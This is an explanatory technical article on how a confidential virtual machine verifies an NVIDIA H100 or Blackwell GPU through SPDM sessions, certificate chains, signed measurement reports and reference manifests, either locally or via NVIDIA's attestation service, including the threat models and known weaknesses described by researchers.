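# Verifying the GPU of a Confidential Virtual Machine, Inside the Guest or Through the Vendor's Service

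## Why does a confidential VM have to check its GPU?

A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a virtual machine whose memory the CPU encrypts and protects from the server's own software. Cloud providers divide a physical server among many customers by giving each a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer. A control program called the hypervisor runs these virtual machines. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can read and change every customer's memory, as can an administrator with enough privileges or an intruder who takes over the server. AMD CPUs with SEV-SNP and Intel CPUs with TDX block this access. The software inside the CVM is called the guest, and the server's own software, including the hypervisor, is called the host. Both features are designed to protect the guest even if the host is hostile.

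*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how the AMD version works. A small security processor on the CPU die generates a separate encryption key for each VM and never releases it to the host. An engine in the memory controller encrypts the guest's data before it reaches the memory chips and decrypts it when it returns. Other hardware checks detect whether the host has swapped one page of memory for another or put back an old one. The CPU also signs a report on what the VM contained when it started, called the CPU quote, which a remote customer can check. The host still decides when the guest runs and still handles its input and output. The customer no longer has to trust the cloud company's staff and software with the contents of memory, but does have to trust AMD's manufacturing, firmware and handling of keys.

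### Why the GPU starts outside the protection

The protected area ends at the edge of the CPU package. Memory chips lie outside it, and so does every device on PCIe, the standard bus that connects a CPU to its expansion cards. This matters little for a network card or a disk, because the guest encrypts the data in software first and the device handles only ciphertext.

A GPU has to compute on the data, so code and data must at some point sit unencrypted in its own memory, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) explains. The team, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed how confidential computing works on NVIDIA's H100 data-centre GPU, the first to support it, by intercepting traffic between the GPU's software and hardware. The CPU also blocks the GPU from reading the guest's private memory directly, so data travel through a staging buffer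 (NVIDIA calls it a "bounce buffer") in ordinary shared memory, which the host can read. The guest's GPU driver therefore encrypts what it puts there, and the GPU decrypts what it takes out.

The guest encrypts the data it sends to the GPU, but its protection extends to the GPU only if the device holding the decryption key is a real H100 whose memory the host cannot access. Otherwise, the guest has given the adversary the key to that data.

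### What the host can do

Gu and colleagues give the host wide powers in their threat model, the list of attacks that a design is meant to withstand. Whoever controls the host can:

- record the traffic between CPU and GPU, and alter it;
- change the GPU's settings from the host or through the baseboard management controller, a small processor with its own network connection that technicians use to administer servers remotely;
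- flash the VBIOS, which is the firmware stored on the GPU board, or update other GPU firmware;
- detach a GPU, reattach it, pull it out of the machine, or assign it to a different confidential VM.

The Linux kernel's developers take a similar view. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, by Reshetova and Bilbao, counts as an attack surface every interface through which the host can pass something to the guest, including the register accesses and configuration data from which a guest learns what devices it has. It also separates malformed input, which crashes or subverts careless code, from well-formed input chosen to do harm. Its example of the second kind is a false time of day, which would affect any program that checks whether a certificate has expired.

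All the threat models exclude denial of service, because the host controls the power and can starve the guest of resources or stop it at any time. Gu and colleagues also exclude sophisticated physical attacks, such as removing a chip's packaging to probe the connections or memory inside.

It is harder to say whether simpler physical attacks are covered. NVIDIA's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), lists among its goals that interposers (probes inserted into a bus) should be unable to leak data from PCIe or from DDR memory. NVIDIA is responsible for protecting PCIe traffic, through encryption. Protecting DDR memory is up to the CPU makers, who do not promise to stop interposers. When researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue read encrypted DDR5 memory traffic with an interposer, in work they named TEE.fail, Intel (2025) replied that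 such attacks remained outside its threat model. Asad and colleagues describe the same limit for AMD. They acknowledge that the cloud company usually both operates the hypervisor, a role the threat model treats as untrusted, and keeps the hardware, a role in which it is assumed not to tamper. For memory, the CPU makers' narrower claim is the one to rely on. The gap also affects the GPU, because the TEE.fail group used attestation keys they had extracted to run GPU workloads outside the protected environment while still passing NVIDIA's checks.

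### Hashes, signatures, certificates and nonces

A guest that wants to know what is on the other end of the bus needs four cryptographic tools.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash. A measurement is a hash that the GPU records of a firmware component or configuration, so comparing two measurements is as good as comparing the firmware or configurations themselves.

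A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner signs data with a private key, which they keep secret, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the owner signed the data and that no one has altered it since. The signature shows who vouches for the contents, but the contents may still be false.

A certificate is a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain party. The signer's own key may need a certificate too, which creates a certificate chain ending at a self-signed root certificate. The chain cannot authenticate its own root, so the checker must already hold a copy from a source it trusts. For the H100, the root certificate is NVIDIA's.

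A nonce is a random number that the requester sends to the GPU, which includes it in its signed reply. Without a nonce, the host could record a healthy GPU's reply and replay it later for a compromised GPU, and the signature would still be valid.

### Attester, verifier and relying party

Attestation combines these tools. A system produces signed claims about itself, and another party checks them before relying on the system. *RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides the standard vocabulary, and its comparison with a passport is the easiest introduction.

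A citizen applies for a passport with a form and a birth certificate. The passport office examines the papers and issues the passport, which the citizen later shows to a border guard, who decides whether to let them in. In attestation terms, the citizen is the attester, the papers are the evidence, the office is the verifier, the passport is the attestation result and the guard is the relying party. The civil register that the office consults loosely corresponds to the reference values, the known-good entries against which a verifier compares the evidence. The guard never sees the birth certificate, so the guard has to trust the office and cannot tell if it was careless.

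For a confidential GPU, the attester is the GPU, and the evidence is its attestation report (a signed list of measurements) and its certificate chain. The reference values come from NVIDIA in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs), which list the expected measurements for each driver and VBIOS version. The relying party is whoever acts on the verdict, such as the guest before it loads a model onto the GPU, or a remote customer deciding whether to send the guest a decryption key. The customer also needs to know about the CPU side, so Intel's documentation for its Trust Authority attestation service defines the attester as the guest's software, the TDX server and the GPU together, with one verifier for the CPU and another for the GPU.

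Birkholz and colleagues let one computer hold several of the roles, and they mention the case in which the verifier and the relying party run on the same machine. A confidential VM that checks its own GPU is an example.

### What confidential mode adds, and who switches it on

GPU confidential mode is an H100 setting that changes how the chip boots, what the host can access and how data crosses the bus. NVIDIA offered it for early access in July 2023 and for general use in February 2024.

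At boot, the GPU runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA (secure boot) and records measurements of what it runs (measured boot). The measurements matter because the threat model assumes the host can flash firmware at will, including an old signed release with a known flaw. A verifier can tell from the measurements which NVIDIA release is running.

The mode also uses a hardware firewall to block the host from the protected region of GPU memory and from most of the control registers, which the host normally reaches through a 16-megabyte window in the PCIe address space. Gu and colleagues read that whole window on one H100, four bytes at a time, with the mode off and then on. With it off, 7.94% of the positions returned a non-zero value and 80.25% returned an error. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 positions, about 0.02%, still returned a non-zero value. NVIDIA does not publish what those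 registers do, and the team asked it to. The scan tested only reads, so it is good evidence that the host can see very little but weaker evidence that it can change very little.

AES-GCM encrypts traffic across the bus and attaches a tag that exposes any alteration, while a running counter prevents the replay of old messages. However, Gu and colleagues found that on the channel carrying commands from the driver to the GPU's management processor, the contents were encrypted but most of the accompanying metadata was not. The exposed metadata included pointers that a host could change to make commands run out of order, twice or not at all. The researchers reported this to NVIDIA. Attestation would not catch this weakness because it checks the firmware against NVIDIA's release, which itself contains the flaw.

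According to NVIDIA, the host, not the guest, turns the GPU's confidential mode on or off, either with commands over PCIe or through the management controller, and then resets the GPU so that the change takes effect. A third setting, developer mode, reopens the performance counters, which full confidential mode disables because they can leak information about a workload. According to NVIDIA's announcement, developer mode disables security protections, whereas Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the encryption stays on and only the counters open up. Both sources agree that programs run through the same steps as in full mode. A workload that runs normally therefore does not show that the GPU is in the right setting.

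A confidential VM has to check its GPU because every ordinary way of inspecting a device passes through interfaces that the host controls. The host could claim that the GPU's confidential-computing mode is on while offering an H100 with protection off, one with outdated firmware, or a software imitation. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting properties of large generative models on TDX machines with H100 GPUs, trusts the GPU hardware but not the link to it, so the guest must obtain attestation from the GPU before relying on its configuration. In *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a performance study of the newer Blackwell generation, the host likewise launches the confidential VM and assigns the devices, while the customer verifies the CPU's evidence and the GPU's mode. The host can carry the GPU's attestation report but can't forge it, because the signing key stays inside the GPU.

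### The sequence, from boot to first workload

Five steps take an H100 from an untrusted device to one that the guest will use.

1. The host enables confidential mode and resets the GPU. The GPU's firmware wipes its memory, raises the firewall and takes its measurements as it boots.
2. The driver in the guest opens a session with the GPU over SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), the standard by which a device proves its identity and agrees encryption keys.
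3. Software in the guest sends a nonce and collects the evidence: the signed attestation report and the certificate chain.
4. A verifier checks the certificates, asks whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them, checks the signature on the report and compares the measurements with the RIMs.
5. If everything passes, the guest puts the GPU in the ready state, the setting that lets workloads run.

The guest sets up an encrypted session with the GPU before verifying it. This does no harm as long as the guest sends nothing secret until verification succeeds. A key exchange alone would also work with an impostor, so the encryption gives no assurance until step 4 confirms that the other end of the session is a genuine GPU in a known state. When the customer has finished, the host resets the GPU, which destroys the session keys and wipes the memory before the next customer gets it.

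The arrangements differ at step 4. A verifier program can run inside the confidential VM, so that the guest checks the evidence itself. Or the guest can send the evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), a cloud service that checks it and returns a signed attestation token stating the result. NVIDIA's *Advanced Documentation* offers both, as well as attestation that the customer manages, and labels the NRAS route "Most Secure". The company's announcement of H100 confidential computing also calls NRAS the primary method and presents local checking as an option for air-gapped machines, which have no outside network connection. It warns that a local verifier may work from stale revocation data or may itself lack integrity. NVIDIA is recommending its own service here, though the warning describes a real weakness. However, a guest that uses NRAS needs a connection to it and must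 disclose to NVIDIA which GPU it is running on. The customer trusts NVIDIA under either arrangement, because NVIDIA made the chip, signed the firmware and published the reference values, so the choice is whether NVIDIA should also check the evidence.

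## How does the guest driver get signed measurements and certificates from the GPU?

The NVIDIA kernel driver in the guest fetches the attestation report and the certificate chain. The GPU prepares most of this evidence while it boots, before any program in the guest requests it.

### How the H100 boots

Besides its compute cores, the H100 contains several small processors that manage the chip. Three of them handle its security:

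- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the firmware for the GSP.
- The GPU System Processor (GSP) takes over from the driver much of the work of setting up and managing the GPU.
- The Secure Processor (SEC2) decrypts and checks data and commands that the guest sends, and wipes memory after use.

Some boards also have a separate security chip, Microchip's CEC1736, which NVIDIA calls the external root of trust (EROT). An NVIDIA engineer described the starting order in the developer forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* The EROT, if there is one, starts first. It controls the board's flash memory and authenticates the FSP's firmware. The FSP's boot ROM, which is code built permanently into the chip, then authenticates the same firmware again. After that, the FSP starts the GSP, which starts SEC2.

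The GSP's firmware comes from a different place. NVIDIA ships it with the driver, so the guest supplies it at each boot. Gu and colleagues pieced together how it reaches the GSP:

1. The driver unpacks two firmware images into shared memory. One is a small loader called the GSP-FMC (First Mutable Code), and the other is the GSP-RM (Resource Manager), the main management software.
2. The driver sends the FSP the loader's address, together with its hash, public key and signature.
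3. The FSP copies the loader, verifies the signature and lets the loader run.
4. The loader copies the GSP-RM into GPU memory and verifies it in turn.
5. The loader starts the GSP-RM.

The host can alter both images while they are in shared memory, but the GPU copies each image and checks its own copy. The check fails if the host altered the image before the copying, and later changes don't reach the GPU.

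The GPU therefore checks some of its firmware only after the driver has begun to communicate with it. In its description of GPU support in OpenShift, Red Hat (2026) says that an "on-die root of trust" verifies the firmware before the operating system can communicate with the GPU. That fits the FSP's firmware but not the GSP's, which the operating system's driver delivers. The NVIDIA engineer also regards the EROT as the more fundamental root of trust on boards that have one, because it starts first and controls updates to the flash memory. The handover from the GSP to SEC2 is still unclear because it happens inside the chip, where Gu and colleagues could not observe it.

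### What the GPU measures

While it boots, the GPU records measurements in a dedicated set of hardware registers, with room for 64 of them. Firmware can extend these registers. In the usual form of this technique, extending a register means hashing its old value together with the new measurement and storing the result:

new value = H(old value ‖ new measurement)

H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Firmware that runs later can add to the record but cannot set a register to a value of its choice, so a compromised stage cannot erase the record of what ran before it.

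In *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a talk by NVIDIA and Microsoft on the H100's generation of GPUs, Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud (2023) group the measurements by what they cover but do not assign each one to a processor.

| Group | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Static hardware settings | Settings that NVIDIA fixes at manufacture | Fuses that control debug access, revoke old firmware or enable confidential computing |
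| VBIOS firmware | Software in the board's flash memory | Signatures of the firmware, tables for setting up the device |
| Driver microcode | Firmware that the driver package carries | Signatures of the code for the security processors |
| Hardware initialisation | Settings made during boot | PCIe firewall, state of the debug interfaces |
| Runtime state | Settings that trusted GPU software makes later | Production or development policy, isolation between customers |

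The GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but not the kernel driver itself, so the word "driver" in the table can be misleading.

Some measurements stay the same throughout a session, while others can change after boot. The guest can request a report at any time, so a long-running workload can check them again. The report also records which mode the host has set, so the guest can tell full confidential mode from developer mode.

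The GPU's measurements include fuses, which are bits in the chip that the manufacturer can set once and nobody can change back. NVIDIA has explained that on certain Hopper GPUs, diagnostics can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel by programming fuses, so the customer doesn't have to return the card. This changes the measurements, and a repaired GPU can therefore fail attestation under driver versions 550.0 to 550.90.12 even though nobody has tampered with it. A mismatch shows only that the GPU differs from what NVIDIA listed, and the reason may be harmless.

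### The device identity key and the attestation key

At manufacture, NVIDIA fuses a unique device identity key into each GPU and issues a certificate for its public half. The GPU does not sign reports with this key. When the GSP starts, its boot ROM runs first and loads the GSP-FMC. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU then combines the fused secret with measurements of the firmware to produce a second key pair, the attestation key. In outline:

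attestation key pair = KeyGen(fused secret, firmware measurements)

The same chip running the same firmware derives the same key pair on every boot. Changing either the chip or the firmware changes the key pair. The GPU then uses its device identity key to sign a certificate for the new attestation key, so NVIDIA doesn't have to take part each time the firmware changes. This looks much like DICE, a Trusted Computing Group standard in which each boot stage derives its secrets from the stage before.

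Using separate device identity and attestation keys limits the damage from a firmware flaw. If an attacker exploits a bug in one release and extracts the attestation key, the owner can install a fixed release, and the GPU then derives a new attestation key that the attacker does not have. The device identity key can stay the same. The stolen key still has a valid certificate, however, so a verifier must also be able to tell an outdated attestation key from a current one.

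A verifier needs the whole chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to NVIDIA, and the guest gets them from two places.

| Certificate | Whose public key it certifies | Who signs it | Where the guest gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The attestation key | The device identity key | GPU |
| Device identity | The device identity key | NVIDIA's provisioner authority | GPU |
| Provisioner | The provisioner authority | NVIDIA's model authority | Driver |
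| Model | The model authority | NVIDIA's root authority | Driver |
| Root | The root authority | Itself | Driver |

The GPU supplies two of the certificates because they are specific to that device. The other three come from NVIDIA's central authorities, so the company can package them with its driver.

In Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud's account, the driver instead builds the device identity certificate from a public key in the GPU's onboard memory. The two accounts may describe different software releases, but the difference does not affect security. A certificate can come from an untrusted source because any alteration breaks its signature. The exception is the root certificate, so the verifier replaces the driver's copy with one it already holds.

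### The SPDM exchange, message by message

SPDM is a standard from the DMTF, an industry body for managing computer hardware. A requester sends requests and a responder answers them. Here the requester is the NVIDIA kernel driver in the guest, and the responder runs on the GSP. The EROT is also an SPDM responder, but it answers through a separate path outside the guest, and only about itself and the flash memory. The driver source published by DragonFly BSD, an operating-system project, places the message buffer in unprotected memory, so the host can read and change everything the two sides exchange before encryption begins.

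The H100 most likely uses SPDM version 1.1. It cannot use version 1.0, which had no encrypted sessions. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* also specifies version 1.1 for the company's network devices.

NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel driver, including the module that opens the SPDM connection. The module relies on libspdm, an open-source library, and the exchange runs in this order:

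1. GET_VERSION: the driver asks which SPDM versions the GPU supports.
2. GET_CAPABILITIES: the driver asks which optional features the GPU has, such as measurements and encrypted sessions.
3. NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS: the driver proposes a hash function, a signature scheme, a key-exchange group and a cipher, and the GPU answers with its selection. NVIDIA hard-codes a single configuration on the driver's side, and the driver stops if the result differs from what it expects.
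4. GET_CERTIFICATE: the driver fetches the GPU's certificates.
5. KEY_EXCHANGE and FINISH: the two sides agree on a shared secret and open an encrypted session.
6. GET_MEASUREMENTS: the driver sends a nonce and receives signed measurements. This step comes later, and the driver can repeat it whenever the guest wants a new report.

The key exchange uses Diffie-Hellman, which lets two parties agree on a secret even if an eavesdropper sees their messages. In the elliptic-curve version, both sides know a public point G on a curve. The driver chooses a random number a and sends aG, and the GPU chooses a random number b and sends bG. The driver multiplies bG by a, the GPU multiplies aG by b, and both get abG. The host sees aG and bG, but nobody knows a practical way to calculate abG from them. The GPU also signs the exchange, so the driver can check that the reply came from the holder of the key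 in the certificate.

According to NVIDIA, its network devices, such as ConnectX-7 adapters, also use SPDM, but their supported commands do not include key exchange. They can prove their identity and report measurements, but unlike the GPU, they do not open an encrypted session.

### Does the driver check the certificates itself?

The driver does not validate the GPU's certificate chain. In step 4 it calls a function to fetch the certificates, and according to a comment beside the call, the function also validates them. But earlier in the same file, NVIDIA replaces libspdm's validation routine with one that only returns true, so any certificate chain passes. According to another comment, NVIDIA did this because the "Verifier is responsible for verifying the certificate chain" and because the change avoids compatibility problems with libspdm.

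A software imitation of a GPU could therefore open a session with a certificate it made itself, and the guest would detect the imitation only when a verifier failed to trace that certificate to NVIDIA's root.

A more careful attacker would try to pair a fake GPU with a real one. The fake GPU would hold the session with the guest, and the host would forward the guest's request for measurements to a genuine H100 elsewhere. The genuine H100 would return a valid report containing the guest's nonce.

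The signature on the key exchange prevents this, provided that the verifier checks the same certificate that the driver used to open the session. If the fake GPU presents its own certificate, the verifier rejects it. If it presents the genuine H100's certificate, it cannot sign the key exchange because it lacks the private key. It could relay the exchange to the genuine H100 for signing, but the signature would then cover the genuine H100's half of the Diffie-Hellman exchange, so the fake GPU could not calculate the shared secret.

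The published source is consistent with this reading but does not prove it. The driver keeps the attestation certificates in the same data structure as the session and wipes both together, which suggests that the guest later receives the certificates from the session. The argument also assumes that the driver is honest.

### Do the measurements travel inside the session?

In one of SPDM's two ways to connect measurements with a session, the requester asks the responder to include a summary hash of its measurements in the key exchange, which ties the firmware to the session from the start. NVIDIA's driver sets this option to "no measurement summary", so the session opens without any information about the firmware.

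The driver can also request measurements through the session after it opens. NVIDIA intends the H100 to work this way, to prevent another device from answering in the GPU's place. The source file that opens the session does not include the measurement request, so it does not show whether the request goes through the encrypted channel. The report can be trusted without encryption because it is signed and contains the nonce, but the session adds evidence about which device answered.

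### The session keys

Once the session is open, the driver retrieves a master secret from it. The SPDM code allows this only once and then erases its own copy. The driver and the GPU each derive 44 keys from the master secret. Gu and colleagues list these keys by the processor that uses them. Copy engines, the hardware units that move data in and out of GPU memory, use 32 of the keys.

| Processor | What the keys protect | Number of keys |
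|---|---|---|
| GSP | Commands and replies between driver and GSP, one key per direction | 2 |
| GSP | Memory transfers between CPU and GSP, one key per direction | 2 |
| GSP | Reports of memory faults, one key for each of two kinds | 2 |
| SEC2 | Work that the guest submits: encryption and integrity keys, for user programs and for the kernel | 4 |
| SEC2 | Commands to wipe memory: one encryption and one integrity key | 2 |
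| Copy engines | Bulk data: eight engines, two directions, user programs and kernel | 32 |

An attacker who captures an encrypted message on one path cannot reuse it on a path with a different key. Several channels in a copy engine share the same keys, but each has its own replay counters.

The session lasts as long as the driver stays loaded. The GPU proposes an interval for heartbeats, which are regular signals that the connection is still alive, and the driver refuses the session if the interval is not the one it expects. According to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, the H100 allows only one driver load per boot. If the driver exits, the GPU locks until the next reset. NVIDIA therefore has users run the driver in persistence mode, which keeps it loaded even when no program is using the GPU.

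### Attestation comes after the session

Some accounts reverse this order. For example, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) states that the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates. This claim appears in a background passage. The paper measured speed and states that it did not measure attestation or audit any security property.

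The driver source contradicts them. The function that opens the connection fetches the certificates and then starts the key exchange without waiting for a verifier's answer. The session also has to come before the rest of the boot because the driver encrypts every later boot command, according to a reply in another NVIDIA forum thread, *Why SPDM session must be established before GSP-RM boots*. Authentication and measurement checks follow once the boot is complete. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list the same order.

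Gu and colleagues say in one place that the session opens before the GSP-RM starts, and in another that it opens after. The forum poster found that the driver's boot code for the H100 opens the session first, and the code is better evidence. Either way, the session opens before attestation.

The GPU also has no keys to release, because it and the guest driver each calculate them independently, and it does not verify its own evidence. The guest does not set the GPU to the ready state until verification succeeds, so the GPU will not run workloads before then. A remote customer may also withhold the key that decrypts a model or dataset until verification succeeds. Asad and Grunseid's claim would be correct for the customer's key.

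### What a guest program requests and receives

A program in the guest does not send SPDM messages itself. It calls the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), a set of functions for monitoring and configuring GPUs. Three of them matter here:

- `nvmlDeviceGetConfComputeGpuCertificate` returns the GPU's certificate chain.
- `nvmlDeviceGetConfComputeGpuAttestationReport` takes a nonce and returns a signed report.
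- `nvmlSystemSetConfComputeGpusReadyState` sets the ready state after verification.

NVIDIA's verifier program follows the same route, and the command-line tool nvidia-smi can also request a report. In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer traced the path and found that NVML passes the request to the kernel driver, which uses libspdm to request signed measurements from the GSP.

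The report has four parts:

1. The request that the driver sent, including the guest's 32-byte nonce.
2. The measurements, in 64 records. Each record names the format of the measurement, gives its size and contains the hash.
3. A block of further information that identifies the driver and VBIOS versions. SPDM calls this data "opaque" because the standard leaves its contents to the manufacturer.
4. A signature made with the attestation key.

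The signature covers the request as well as the reply, so it also protects the nonce and the version numbers.

The verifier needs the version numbers to find the right reference values, since a hash does not identify the release it came from. The numbers are precise, such as the minimum VBIOS version of 96.00.D9.00 that NVIDIA's release notes for its 580-series software require for single-GPU confidential mode on an H100. The block also holds information that is more useful to read than to hash. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list as signed plain text the size of the protected memory, the product type, whether the GPU is partitioned among several users, and a log of events.

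### Which processor signs the report?

NVIDIA's own material contains three accounts of which GPU component produces the signed report. Gu and colleagues found that the company's patents assign this job to SEC2 and give it sole access to the device identity key. An NVIDIA presentation attributes the report to the FSP. The engineer on NVIDIA's forum said the GSP has two separate partitions, an SPDM partition that reads and writes the messages and an attestation partition that signs them.

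The engineer's account is the most convincing because it is the most specific, concerns the H100 as shipped, and agrees with the evidence that the SPDM responder runs on the GSP and that the attestation key is created as the GSP boots. A patent may describe a design that the company later changed. The separate partition would also be a sensible precaution, because the code that handles messages from the untrusted bus would not have direct access to the signing key.

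Gu and colleagues conclude that the disagreement doesn't affect users, since all of these processors are inside the trusted boundary. That holds for anyone checking a report, because the signature is the same whichever processor makes it. It is less true for someone estimating how dangerous a firmware bug is, because a flaw in the GSP's firmware is a greater threat to the attestation key if the key is stored on the GSP.

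### What changes with Blackwell

Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, keeps most of this design. In *drm/nouveau*, a set of changes to an open-source Linux driver for NVIDIA GPUs, Skeggs (2025) notes that Blackwell reuses most of the boot code written for Hopper. Skeggs works at NVIDIA, but his code does not support confidential computing, so it is evidence only about the ordinary boot.

Gu and colleagues read NVIDIA's driver and found one difference in the boot chain between GPU generations. On Hopper, the FSP starts the GSP. From Blackwell onwards, SEC2 can also start it, by a similar procedure. They suggest that NVIDIA is moving its early security functions into SEC2, but they infer this from the driver's code and NVIDIA has not confirmed it.

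How the links between GPUs are protected changes more from Hopper to Blackwell. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud described a plan for Hopper GPUs to share a key and encrypt data before sending it to one another over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. When Gu and colleagues studied Hopper, NVIDIA had disabled the use of several GPUs together in confidential mode. Blackwell encrypts traffic on the NVLink connections themselves, and Asad and Grunseid ran confidential workloads across eight B200 GPUs in one server.

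Each of those GPUs still has its own SPDM session with the guest. The encryption for a session runs on about one CPU core at a time, and extra threads do not help. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, transfers to a single GPU ran at 10.2 GB/s with one or four threads and at 5.4 GB/s with sixteen.

NVIDIA's 580-series release notes list the B200 as generally available in confidential mode with one GPU per confidential VM. Data still pass through an encrypted staging buffer in shared memory, as on the H100. According to the notes, this mode does not yet support replacing session keys during a session (key rotation) on Blackwell, so a guest that keeps its driver loaded for months uses the same keys throughout.

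## How does a verifier turn the evidence into a pass or a fail?

The guest now has a certificate chain and a signed report, but the report could be a forgery, a replay, or an authentic report from a GPU running the wrong firmware. A verifier first checks that a genuine NVIDIA GPU produced the report in response to this request. It then compares the hashes in the report with those NVIDIA published for the same driver and VBIOS versions.

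The algorithm is the same whether it runs in the guest or at NRAS. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists the errors each verifier can return, and both lists include a wrong nonce, a bad signature on the report, a revoked certificate and a missing RIM file.

### The algorithm, step by step

The steps below combine Gu and colleagues' description with the log of a successful H100 verification that a developer, clauverjat (2024), posted in *Output of nvtrust/guest_tools/attestation_sdk/tests/SmallCombinedTest.py*. The two differ slightly in order, which matters little because the GPU has to pass every check.

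1. Count the certificates and replace the root. The chain must contain exactly five certificates. The verifier puts its own copy of the root in place of the driver's, because a compromised driver could supply a chain that ends in the attacker's root.
2. Validate the device chain. The verifier checks the signature on each certificate with the public key from the certificate above it, and checks that none has expired. Without this step, an imitation GPU could present a certificate that claims to descend from NVIDIA's root but that no NVIDIA key ever signed.
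3. Ask about revocation. The verifier asks NVIDIA's OCSP service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates. If an attacker extracts a GPU's keys, the signatures on its certificates remain valid, so nothing in the chain itself would warn the verifier.
4. Match the firmware identity. The certificate chain and the report each contain a firmware identity (FWID), and the two must agree. Without this check, a key that the GPU derived under one firmware release could sign a report that names another.
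5. Check the nonce. The report must contain the 32-byte nonce sent with the request. Otherwise, the host could return a report that the GPU signed last week, before someone flashed its VBIOS.
6. Check the signature on the report, using the public key in the attestation certificate. Certificates are not secret, so the host could otherwise attach a genuine GPU's chain to a report it had written itself.
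7. Read the driver and VBIOS versions from the report. A verifier in the guest also compares them with the versions that the driver gives. The signed numbers decide which reference values apply, so the comparison mostly catches mix-ups, such as a report from a different GPU.
8. Fetch and check the driver RIM. The verifier checks the file's layout, certificates, revocation status, version and signature. If it skipped these checks, whoever delivered the file could choose what counts as correct firmware.
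9. Fetch and check the VBIOS RIM in the same way. NVIDIA releases drivers and VBIOS versions separately, so neither file covers the whole GPU.
10. Merge the expected values from the two RIMs into one list. The check fails if both files have an active value for the same record.
11. Compare the report with the list, record by record. Until this step, the verifier knows only that a genuine GPU signed the hashes, which would also be true of a GPU in the wrong state.

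An attacker who holds a stolen attestation key from an old firmware release can pass step 4 by writing the old release's identity into a forged report, though the attacker cannot write the new release's identity. From the claims, a relying party can learn only whether the two identities match, not whether they are current.

Step 2 depends on the guest's clock, which the host can falsify. Expiry matters more for RIM files than for devices. In a sample result for an NVSwitch (a chip that connects GPUs) in NVIDIA's *Configuring attestation*, the device's certificates expire in the year 9999, but the certificates for its BIOS RIM expired on 20 May 2026. A driver or VBIOS version can therefore start to fail because its RIM's certificates have expired. NVIDIA advises users to move to a newer version when that happens.

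### Where the expected values come from

NVIDIA generates the RIMs as part of its driver and VBIOS builds. Their format follows the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) Information Model*, which specifies files that list the measurements a manufacturer expects. GPU RIMs are SWID tags, XML files that describe a piece of software.

NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* prints a shortened sample for a Blackwell GPU. It names NVIDIA as the creator and gives the GPU model and driver version (590.16). After that comes a list of entries, one for each measurement record. Each entry has these fields:

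- `index`: the number of the record, counting from 0;
- `active`: whether the entry holds a value to compare;
- `alternatives`: how many different values are acceptable;
- `Hash0`: the first acceptable value, a SHA-384 hash;
- `size`: the length of the hash, which is 48 bytes.

The verifier skips inactive entries, which in the sample hold only placeholder zeros. NVIDIA therefore decides which of the 64 records count, and a record that neither RIM marks as active can hold any value.

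The file ends with a signature and four certificates. To verify it, the verifier:

1. removes the signature block, because a signature cannot cover itself;
2. rewrites the rest in a standard form, because the same XML content can be written with different spacing or attribute order;
3. hashes the result and compares it with the hash in the signature block;
4. checks NVIDIA's signature on that block with the public key in the RIM's own certificate;
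5. adds its own copy of the RIM root certificate to the four in the file, and validates the chain.

The verifier checks the layout first because of a known weakness in XML signatures: if a file contains two lists of measurements, poorly written software might verify the signature on one and read the expected values from the other. A strict schema rejects files with unexpected parts.

Verifiers download RIMs from NVIDIA's RIM service. According to a page on the Internet Engineering Task Force wiki, the service can list the identifiers of all available files or return the file for a given identifier. Each identifier is specific to one version, such as `NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05` for a Hopper driver or `NV_GPU_VBIOS_1010_0200_882_96005E0001` for a VBIOS. The last part of the VBIOS identifier is the version, 96.00.5E.00.01, without the dots. The reply contains the file, its hash, its format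 and the date of its last update, but doesn't specify how long to keep a copy, so each verifier has to decide that. The wiki's examples, from April 2025, use no password or key, whereas NVIDIA's guide now shows requests with an API key from a developer account.

The host carries this traffic and can interfere with it, but the damage is limited. If the host changes the RIM file, the signature check fails. If it sends a genuine RIM for another version, the version check fails. If it blocks the download, the verifier has no reference values to compare against and the GPU fails verification, which is a denial of service.

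Customers still have to take the expected values on trust. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the developer also asked whether anyone could reproduce the measurements without querying a GPU, and the reply did not describe a way to do so.

### Merging the two lists

Let D be the set of record numbers that are active in the driver RIM and V the set that are active in the VBIOS RIM. For each record i, let mᵢ be the value in the report and Aᵢ the set of acceptable values. The GPU passes if both of these conditions hold:

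- D ∩ V = ∅ (no record is active in both files);
- mᵢ ∈ Aᵢ for every i in D ∪ V (every active record has an acceptable value).

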